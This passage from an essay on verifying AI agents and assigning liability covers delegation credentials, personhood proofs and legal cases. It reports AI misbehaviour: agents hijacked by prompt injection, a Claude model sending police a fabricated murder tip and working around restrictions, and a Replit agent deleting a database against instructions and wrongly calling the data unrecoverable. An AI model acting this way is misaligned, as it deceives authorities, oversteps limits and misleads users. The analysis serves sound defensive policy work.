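If malicious text starts spreading from agent to agent, the railway can also close the agents' entrance and keep selling to people. But Chan and colleagues warned in 2025 that the opportunity to introduce such entrances might not last. Agents then struggled with websites designed for people, so an easier alternative would have helped them. They have since become much better at using ordinary websites, so the agents' entrance now has to offer more than convenience.

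Strict refusal could also favour large companies. Anyone can publish keys under Web Bot Auth, but a website may accept only the addresses of a few well-known AI companies, which would block a useful agent that a student wrote at home. Chan and colleagues recommended in *IDs for AI Systems* that services slow down agents without IDs but still let them in. That seems a sensible default for checking timetables or buying cheap tickets, but not for withdrawing all the money from a bank account.

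### Agents that use a person's login

NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future* describes a common pattern in which people give their agent a password. A website can't easily tell such an agent from its owner. If the traveller's agent signs in with the traveller's password and pays with a saved card, there is no delegation credential, no $80 limit and no signature from the agent. The railway's records will show that the traveller bought the ticket. Refusing unsigned requests doesn't help, because the login is genuine.

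The same problem arises when an agent runs on its owner's computer under the owner's account. It can open the same files and use the same stored passwords as the owner, and the logs won't show which of them acted. Companies can forbid this and give each agent its own account, but shops can't impose that on their customers. NIST reports that work on linking an agent's own credentials to a consumer's identity is still at an early stage, and that people will keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also easy.

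Shops and banks could make password sharing less attractive. For example, a bank could require approval on the customer's phone for every payment made through an ordinary login, but let an agent with a signed spending limit buy things without interruption. This would give honest customers a reason to use the signed credential.

### A valid signature on a bad purchase

A signature protects an order only after the agent has decided what to buy. Suppose that, while comparing fares, the agent reads a web page with hidden text telling it to buy from a certain reseller. If this attack, known as prompt injection, succeeds, the agent will sign the order with its own genuine key. Aviv (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, examined version 0.2 of AP2 and concluded that valid signatures alone do not ensure that a purchase reflects what the user wanted. A camera that signs its photos has a similar weakness,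 since it will also sign a photo of a screen.

AP2's designers accept this. According to *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), the protocol's security document states that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" and treats every agent as a potential attacker. The protocol relies instead on limits that software checks before the payment goes through. How well this works depends on what the limits cover:

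| Limits in the traveller's credential | Worst purchase a malicious page could cause |
|---|---|
| None | Anything the payment card allows |
| Under $80 | Almost $80 to a fraudster |
| Under $80, railway only | A railway ticket the traveller can't use |
| Under $80, railway only, fixed route and time | A $79 ticket when a $60 one was available |

The last row is a loss of $19, which most travellers could tolerate. However, *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* found that the sample AP2 deployment for purchases the user is present to approve leaves the limits empty. The sample for purchases made without the user present includes a list of permitted payees and a price range. A developer who starts from the wrong sample could therefore build a shopping agent whose signatures are all valid but whose spending is limited only by the card.

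Tighter limits also make the agent less useful. An agent that may only buy from the railway can't buy a $30 coach ticket when the trains are full. And spending limits don't protect information, so a hijacked agent may still reveal the traveller's address or plans.

People who get too many approval requests stop reading them, which weakens the obvious safeguard of asking the traveller before each purchase. NIST compares this to an attack in which criminals send so many login prompts to someone's phone that the person eventually taps "approve". Suppose an agent asks for approval 40 times a day and one request in 2,000 is harmful. The user will see a harmful request about once every 50 days, after approving roughly 2,000 harmless ones, and is unlikely to notice it. If the agent asks only when a purchase would break the agreed limits, the user may see one request a week and is much more likely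 to read it.

### Sub-agents and shared limits

Agents often divide a task. The traveller's agent might ask a second agent to search for fares, and the second might ask a third to make the booking. The railway then receives an order from an agent the traveller has never heard of.

The usual solution is to let each agent pass on no more permission than it has. The traveller's agent could give the search agent permission to read fares, and the booking agent permission to spend $80 at the railway. The railway would check a chain of signatures leading back to the traveller. NIST describes draft standards for carrying permissions along such chains. Web Bot Auth lets several parties sign the same request, but Meunier and Major specify that one signature covering another does not express delegation or consent, so that information has to come from somewhere else.

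Spending can exceed the traveller's limit even when every link in the chain is valid. If the agent passes the $80 permission to five booking agents and each buys a $76 ticket, the traveller pays $380, although no single purchase breaks the rule. This can also happen without sub-agents if one agent uses the same credential at two shops at the same moment, because each shop sees an unused permission for one ticket.

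A shared record of how much of the permission is left would fix this. *Provable Authority* describes a service that sets aside the money from the overall limit before the purchase, then issues a credential that works only once. The second shop's request would fail because the first had already reserved the $76. The service has to be available for every purchase, though, and it learns about all of them.

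Purpose is harder to pass on than permission. The traveller may have wanted a cheap ticket that allows changes, but the booking agent received only "under $80, Friday morning" and bought one that doesn't. Because nobody wrote that preference down, software can't check it the way it can check the price against the limit.

When something goes wrong, investigators need to trace sub-agents back to whoever started them. Chan and colleagues propose linking each new agent's ID to the ID of the agent that created it. In their example, a user asks one agent to run an influence campaign, and it creates many others that each target one person. Without linked IDs, the victims' complaints would look unrelated. Ordinary login tokens can't provide this link, because each works with only one service.

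### What the records reveal

A file of signed receipts from one traveller's agent would show where the traveller went, when, and what else the agent bought. If the agent uses the same identifier everywhere, shops can combine their records. Chan and colleagues add that leaked records could help attackers choose wealthy targets and plant malicious text on the websites a target's agent visits most.

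Web Bot Auth reduces this risk by identifying the company behind the agent. Meunier and Major advise against tying a key to an individual. All of the company's customers then look alike to a website, which protects their privacy but makes it hard for the website to block only the users who abuse it. If ten of a company's million users abuse a website, the website can block the company's key, but the other 999,990 users also lose access. The company could prevent this by acting on complaints against particular users, since it knows who they are.

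A delegation credential can be more specific without naming the traveller to everyone. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the user's identity and disclose it only in certain circumstances, much as internet providers give customer details to criminal investigators. The railway would see that a known intermediary can identify the traveller, and would ask for the name only in a dispute. As with escrow for photographers' data, this works only if the intermediary keeps the information safe.

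Even a well-designed record shows only that an identified agent acted within its permission. A website might also want assurance that the agent is safe to deal with, which an auditor could certify. Chan and colleagues mention the precedent of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices, often without checking them. A 2009 study found that the websites it had certified were significantly less trustworthy than those it hadn't. Dishonest sites had more to gain from certification. Certificates for agents could also attract dishonest applicants unless someone checks the auditors' work.

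### Proof of personhood

Proof of personhood is the closest counterpart to a camera's signature for actions. It is a credential showing that an account belongs to a real person who holds only one such credential. Chan and colleagues say it identifies a unique human anonymously but doesn't identify AI systems.

An issuer first checks that an applicant is a real person who hasn't enrolled before, using identity documents or a body scan, such as the World project's iris scan. The person's phone can then prove to a website that it holds a valid credential without revealing which one. In a good design, the phone gives each website a different pseudonym. A railway would recognise a returning customer, but it couldn't match that customer with an account at a bookshop.

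The credential is most useful for counting people. Chan and colleagues mention a man accused of taking millions of dollars from music streaming services by generating songs and playing them through many fake accounts. If each account needed its own personhood credential, a fraudster would need 10,000 people to open 10,000 accounts. The rule would work just as well if nobody could tell AI music from human music.

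Personhood credentials are much weaker evidence that a person took a particular action. Anyone can enrol and then let an agent use the credential, so a post from a verified person may still be entirely AI-written. People can also rent their credentials out. Suppose a concert hall sells four tickets to each person, and a tout wants 2,000 to resell at a profit of $50 each. The tout needs 500 credentials. Renting them at $10 each would cost $5,000, or $2.50 per ticket, leaving a profit of $47.50 on each. If the hall permanently bans any credential it catches being rented, people will charge more to lend theirs, because they risk losing their own access.

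Enrolment is also technically difficult, because the issuer has to compare each new person with everyone already enrolled. Suppose a body scan wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons. With 10 million people enrolled, a newcomer would produce an average of ten false matches, and the issuer would turn away nearly everybody. To wrongly reject only 1% of newcomers, the scan could produce only one false match per billion comparisons. Identity documents avoid this problem, but they exclude people who have none, and somebody with two passports may be able to enrol twice.

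People who can't enrol face much the same problem as witnesses with old phones. If a website with 10 million users required the credential and 3% of them couldn't get one, it would shut out 300,000 people. They would probably include refugees, people whose documents don't match their current name, and people who reasonably refuse to have their eyes scanned. The harm grows as more services require the credential, because people without one may then be unable to rent a flat, apply for a job or complain to a public office online. A website can reduce the harm by letting them do the same things more slowly or in person.

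Pseudonyms protect people from websites better than from issuers. An issuer may know who has enrolled, and if it can withdraw credentials, a government could use it to cut a critic off from hundreds of services at once. When someone loses their phone, the issuer has to give them a new credential but not a second identity, so it needs to keep something that identifies them, such as a code derived from an iris scan. If that data leaks, people can't change their irises as they would a password.

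These burdens are hard to justify for reading a newspaper or posting a comment, where anonymity is valuable and one extra account does little harm. They are easier to justify when a service has to ration something scarce. An agent could present a personhood credential along with its delegation credential to show that a real person is responsible for it, without naming that person. A railway that limits each person to four cheap tickets could then accept orders from agents and people on the same terms, without having to find out which placed an order.

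## Who answers for what an AI agent does

Suppose a railway accepts an agent's order and the traveller complains that the ticket is for the wrong day. Finding out whether the traveller or the software pressed "buy" doesn't settle who should pay. Rules about responsibility might settle it, or the railway's own policy on which requests it acts on. For media, those two approaches can work without detection only if victims can prove the harm without knowing which tool made the content, and can find somebody worth suing or fining. People also need time to check the content before relying on it.

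### Whether the same conditions hold for actions

Harm from an agent is usually easy to prove. A bank statement shows the wrong charge, and a false report to the police is false whoever wrote it. But many laws also depend on what somebody knew or intended. Fraud requires a person who knew the statement was untrue, and when an agent invents something during a long task, there may be no such person.

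People can also use the question of which tool acted as an excuse. If the law held people to their own purchases but released them from their agents' purchases, anyone who regretted buying a coat could say "my agent did it". The shop would then have to work out which customers had used an agent, and it usually can't. This problem resembles the liar's dividend, and the simplest way to avoid it is to hold people to both kinds of purchase on the same terms.

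Finding somebody to hold responsible is easier for some actions than others. A purchase leaves a record of a payment card and a delivery address, but an anonymous web form leaves very little. Most people get their agents from a company that knows who they are, but someone who runs an open model at home can be as hard to trace as the maker of the Basu video.

The time available to check a request or a piece of media changes most. A newsroom can hold a suspicious clip for a day, while a shop's software may accept an order in under a second and pass it to a warehouse system that acts on it immediately. The recipient of a request still controls when to act on it, so a bank can delay a transfer until morning if it has decided in advance which transfers to delay.

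### The user answers as principal

Contract law has dealt with automated buyers for decades. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that 49 US states have adopted, lets two "electronic agents" make a contract even if no human reviewed what they did. The federal E-SIGN Act also allows this, as long as the software's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. Neither law goes into much detail about when an action is attributable, because in 1999 the typical electronic agent was a program that reordered stock when supplies ran low.

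Courts have tended to treat software as its user's tool. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered trades that a market maker's program had made at about 250 times the going price for a cryptocurrency, after a fault at the exchange cut off its price data. The exchange had reversed the trades, but the majority upheld the contracts. They asked what the programmer knew when writing the program and found no sign that the programmer was trying to exploit anyone's mistake. That test suits a program that always responds the same way to the same input, but it is much less helpful for an agent whose programmers could not have predicted the order it placed.

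The argument for holding users responsible is that they choose the agent, set its limits and benefit from its work. A shop doesn't need to know whether software was involved in a purchase, so the rule would still work if detection failed completely. US debit payment rules already treat lending a card to another person this way. The customer is generally responsible for everything that person spends, even beyond what the customer agreed to, until the customer tells the bank that the person is no longer authorized. It is unsettled whether this rule covers lending a card to software.

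The main objection is that users often can't prevent the mistake. A traveller can set an $80 limit but can't inspect the model for weaknesses or see the hidden text that hijacked it. The 1999 model law lets an individual cancel some mistakes made while dealing with another party's software, such as typing 100 instead of 10, if the software offered no chance to correct them. It doesn't mention mistakes by the individual's own software. The UN's 2024 model law on automated contracting, which countries may choose to adopt, goes further. One provision stops the other party from relying on an automated action that the user could not reasonably have expected, if the other party knew or should have known this. Under that test, a shop that sold an agent 400 identical train tickets for one passenger would have trouble enforcing the sale.

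A dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity has given the user-as-principal view some support. Perplexity's Comet browser can shop on Amazon for a user. Amazon complained that Comet did not identify itself as an agent, and obtained a preliminary injunction against it. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, vacated the injunction on 4 August 2026. Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot* reports that the court thought Amazon unlikely to show that the tool had "accessed" its servers in violation of computer hacking laws. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, on the court's reasoning, the user accesses the site.

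Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and called the tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). That ended the argument over the injunction for now, but Begeek's *Perplexity force Amazon à accepter une nouvelle réalité du web* (2026) reported that the lawsuit was continuing.

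The court was interpreting hacking law at an early stage of a case, and did not decide who pays when Comet buys the wrong thing. But if the user counts as the visitor under hacking law, a shop has a good argument that the user is also the buyer. That would be a reasonable trade-off for shops, which would lose one legal way to keep agents out but could hold the user to each order.

### The deployer answers for its product

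Responsibility is clearer when a business uses an agent to deal with the public. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply for the discount up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. Another page on the site stated that the airline did not give the discount after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him.

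In February 2024, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a member of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion, in effect, that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, calling it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline was responsible for the whole site, and that Moffatt had no reason to know that one part was more accurate than another. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, for a total of about C$812 with interest and fees.

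A small claims tribunal doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning is hard to fault. The airline chose the chatbot, saved money by using it, and could have tested its answers on fares. Nobody had to decide whether a human or a machine had written the message, because the airline would have owed the same amount if a careless employee had made the mistake.

Later cases may be harder than *Moffatt*, where the victim knew whose chatbot it was and had kept a screenshot. A stranger who receives a message from a business's agent online may not know whose agent it is or have a record of the message. Many people also wouldn't spend months pursuing C$650, so a deployer that makes 1,000 such mistakes may pay for only a few. A small shop that rents its chatbot from a large AI company could complain that it can't repair the model and may lack the bargaining power to recover what it pays out.

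### The developer answers for defects

Only the developer can correct a weakness in the model for every user at once. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has prevented anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Under this law, neither developers nor deployers can use Air Canada's argument. But the law creates no new liability, and defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm or could not have foreseen it.

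The EU's revised Product Liability Directive goes further by treating software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and the link between them, but not carelessness. A court can presume a defect that seems likely if the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the Directive into their own law, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. It compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but not for purely financial loss, such as a traveller's useless $76 ticket.

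It is also hard to say when an agent is defective. Suppose an agent books the wrong ticket once in 1,000 purchases, and people who book for themselves get it wrong three times in 1,000. The agent makes fewer mistakes, yet under strict liability its developer would pay for all its errors, while nobody pays people for their own. At $76 a ticket, the developer could cover the cost by charging only 7.6 cents more per purchase. Rare disasters are harder to price. If one action in 10 million causes a $50 million loss, the average loss is $5 per action, but few developers have enough experience to know whether the true rate is one in 10 million or one in a million.

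Developers also reply that they can't see what a deployer connects to a model or what a user asks for. That argument has some force for a company that only sells access to a model. It has much less for one that runs the agent on its own servers, keeps the logs and can stop the agent before it submits anything. It is irrelevant to an open model with no company behind it, because only the user could be held responsible.

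### Whoever could prevent the harm most cheaply

Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should place a loss on the party that could have avoided it at the lowest cost. In an invented example, agents make a million purchases at $76 each, and one in 1,000 is wrong, for a total loss of $76,000.

| Precaution | Cost | Share of errors it stops | Loss avoided | Net gain |
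|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users spend 20 seconds checking each order, at $20 an hour | $111,000 | 90% | $68,400 | −$42,600 |
| Shops hold agents' orders for ten minutes so that users can cancel | $15,000 | 50% | $38,000 | $23,000 |
| The agent company compares each order with the user's terms | $20,000 | 80% | $60,800 | $40,800 |

The most thorough precaution is the worst one here because it wastes the time the agent was meant to save. The agent company should bear the loss, because it would then spend $20,000 to prevent $60,800 in errors. That would leave only $15,200 in errors, no longer enough to justify what a ten-minute hold would cost the shops.

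A court wouldn't have this table. It would hear from three parties, each with an expert witness who thinks one of the others could have prevented the error for less. Arguing over a $76 ticket would cost many times more than the loss, and nobody could know in advance whether to take precautions. The principle is therefore much better suited to writing simple rules than to deciding individual cases. Britain's refund scheme for payment fraud splits each refund equally between two firms, giving up some accuracy to avoid such arguments.

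Workable rules would probably separate what an outsider is owed from who finally bears the loss. The railway could hold the traveller to any order within the limits it was shown. If the agent broke those limits, the company that runs it would reimburse the traveller. If the railway accepted a $95 order despite an $80 limit in the signed delegation credential, the railway would bear the loss. These outcomes depend on documents that all three already have. The traveller would bear the loss when the instructions were vague, which seems fair, and when a malicious page caused a bad purchase within the limits, which seems less fair. Card issuers could absorb the losses from malicious pages through their existing refund procedures, as they do with stolen card numbers.

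### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent the Philadelphia police what looked like a person's tip about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic was running the model in an automated test, and Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that its task was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". One of those pages was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a police site with a form for tips.

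Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in anywhere, open accounts, buy things, give out personal data or send anything destructive. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes the company as saying that "the instructions did not rule out form submissions". The model wrote in its tip that it might have information and recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) adds that the page gave no description of a perpetrator. The model asked the police to get in touch but left the name and contact fields empty.

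The tip went to spam and never reached the centre that vets tips. Anthropic found it on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the company shut down the testing process, added a validation step for future tests and told the police on 7 October (8 October, according to Anthropic). The police then searched their records and found the message. They called the delay unacceptable and objected to an AI system presenting invented information as if it came from a person who knew something about a killing.

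Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) groups the tip with other cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic judges that the cases identified so far had "minimal real-world impact". It attributes most of the behaviour in the report to persistence, meaning Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. That explanation doesn't fit the tip well, since Claude faced no restriction. Anthropic's more specific explanation is that Claude seems to have been producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone. The empty contact fields are consistent with this, though Claude's intent would have made no difference to a detective who spent a day on the tip.

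A signed identity could have helped if Anthropic had applied it to all of the test's web traffic. The police site could then have rejected the form automatically, or at least recorded that it came from Anthropic's software. The check would have had to be automatic because nobody looked at the tip until October. The site could not have required signatures from everyone, since a tip line has to accept frightened people who won't identify themselves, so signing would have depended entirely on Anthropic. A list of what the agent was allowed to do would probably have helped more, because the model did something that nobody had thought to include in Anthropic's list of forbidden actions.

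Under a liability rule, the responsible party would have been easy to identify, because Anthropic was the user, the deployer and the developer. But the rule would have achieved little, since the police may have lost a few hours of staff time, and the prospect of repaying a few hundred dollars wouldn't make any AI company redesign its tests. Pennsylvania makes it a crime to pretend to give the police information about an offence while knowing that one has none, but nobody at Anthropic seems to have known about the tip when the model sent it. ABC News mentions a lawsuit against OpenAI over agents that entered the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform, during a test. Companies may learn more about their liability from that case, because it involves an actual intrusion.

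A fixed penalty for automated false reports could apply even without damages or intent, but it would have to reward companies that own up. The police learned about the tip only because Anthropic told them, and a penalty that falls hardest on companies that disclose would discourage others from doing so. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery could have shortened only the last nine of the 81 days. To shorten the first 72, a rule would have to require companies to review, within days, what their agents submit to outside sites. Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026) carried news that, in the same week, the White House was requiring AI companies to report security incidents, though a false tip that breached no system may not count as one.

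Only the site's spam filter made a practical difference that night. It kept the tip from investigators without anyone knowing that a machine had written it. But the police have not explained why the tip went to spam. If it was because the name was missing, the filter may also be discarding messages from real witnesses.

Suspicion also works less well as the volume grows. Suppose a site gets 2,000 tips a year, of which 100 are genuine, and its filter discards 98% of the junk and 5% of the genuine tips. Detectives receive 95 genuine tips and 38 worthless ones. At two minutes each, somebody could skim the 1,867 discarded tips in about 62 hours. If agents increase the junk a hundredfold, the same filter passes 3,800 worthless tips, and only about one in 41 tips that detectives read is genuine. Skimming the discarded tips would take more than 6,000 hours. Philadelphia received one known false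 tip from this test, but an agent that sent one an hour would have sent 1,728 before Anthropic noticed.

### Requests that may come from machines

A service that can't tell people from agents can assume that any unsigned request may come from a machine. It then stops treating a fluent message, a plausible story or many similar messages as evidence that people are behind them.

| Service | Can it ask everyone for proof? | Who loses out | A fallback for them |
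|---|---|---|---|
| Bank transfers | Yes, because customers already have accounts | People without a suitable phone | Approval at a branch |
| Tax returns and court filings | Yes, because filers already have to identify themselves | People with no lawyer or identity documents | Filing in person |
| Public comments on new rules | Only if officials want to count people | People who fear being named | Officials read unsigned comments but don't count them |
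| Police tip lines | No | Frightened witnesses | Police confirm a tip before acting on it |
| Emergency lines | No | Anyone in danger | Help leaves at once, and officers confirm before using force |

For payments and filings, assuming that AI detection will eventually fail mostly formalises existing practice. A tax office has never accepted a stranger's return because it was well written, and it loses little by refusing an unsigned one.

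Public comments are a harder case, and faking them was a problem before AI agents. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including more than 7.7 million that one college student had submitted under invented names using simple software. Requiring all commenters to prove they are people would stop this, but it would also silence an employee who wants to criticise the company being regulated. Officials can avoid most of the problem by not treating comments as votes. A good argument about broadband prices is as useful from an agent as from a person, and repeating a bad argument does not make it more useful. Officials would still need a way to group near-identical comments, and a separate survey or verified petition to learn how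 many people hold a view.

An emergency line can't ask callers for proof before it sends help. If one call in 200 is false and the operator spends two minutes verifying each, 199 genuine callers, some of them having heart attacks, wait two extra minutes for every false call. But believing every call can also get people killed. In December 2017 Tyler Barriss, calling from Los Angeles, made up a shooting and a hostage-taking at a house in Wichita, Kansas. A police officer shot dead Andrew Finch, who lived there and had nothing to do with the call. Barriss was sentenced to 20 years in prison. An AI agent could place many more such calls. It makes sense to send the ambulance and police immediately, then have officers look for signs that the report is true before anyone fires.

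### Checks before an action nobody can undo

In the Wichita case, the authorities enforced liability as fully as they could. They found the caller, proved the harm and imposed a heavy sentence, but they could not reverse Finch's death. The same limit applies to smaller irreversible losses, such as a cryptocurrency payment or a leaked address.

An agent's action is worth checking beforehand if the check costs less than the average loss it prevents. Suppose one action in 1,000 is wrong, and a check that would catch every error costs $2. For a $76 ticket with a 90% refund, the unrecoverable loss is $7.60, or less than a cent per purchase on average, so the check isn't worth buying. For a $50,000 transfer that the bank can't recall, the average loss is $50, so the check is worth buying. Making an action reversible can therefore be as good as making it accurate. In July 2025, a Replit coding agent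 deleted a customer's live database although the customer had told it to change nothing. The agent wrote that the data couldn't be recovered, but the customer got it back by restoring an earlier version.

Services can allow time to stop or undo an action. A bank can hold a first transfer to a new account overnight, and a cloud company can keep deleted files for 30 days. A hold will delay urgent requests, so the bank also needs a faster way to verify them, such as the call-back that would have saved Arup its HK$200 million.

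If the check is to ask the user, the bank should ask them directly and not through the agent. A hijacked agent could describe a transfer to a fraudster as a deposit on a flat. The bank's own app would show the amount and the account, and that the user has never paid that account before.
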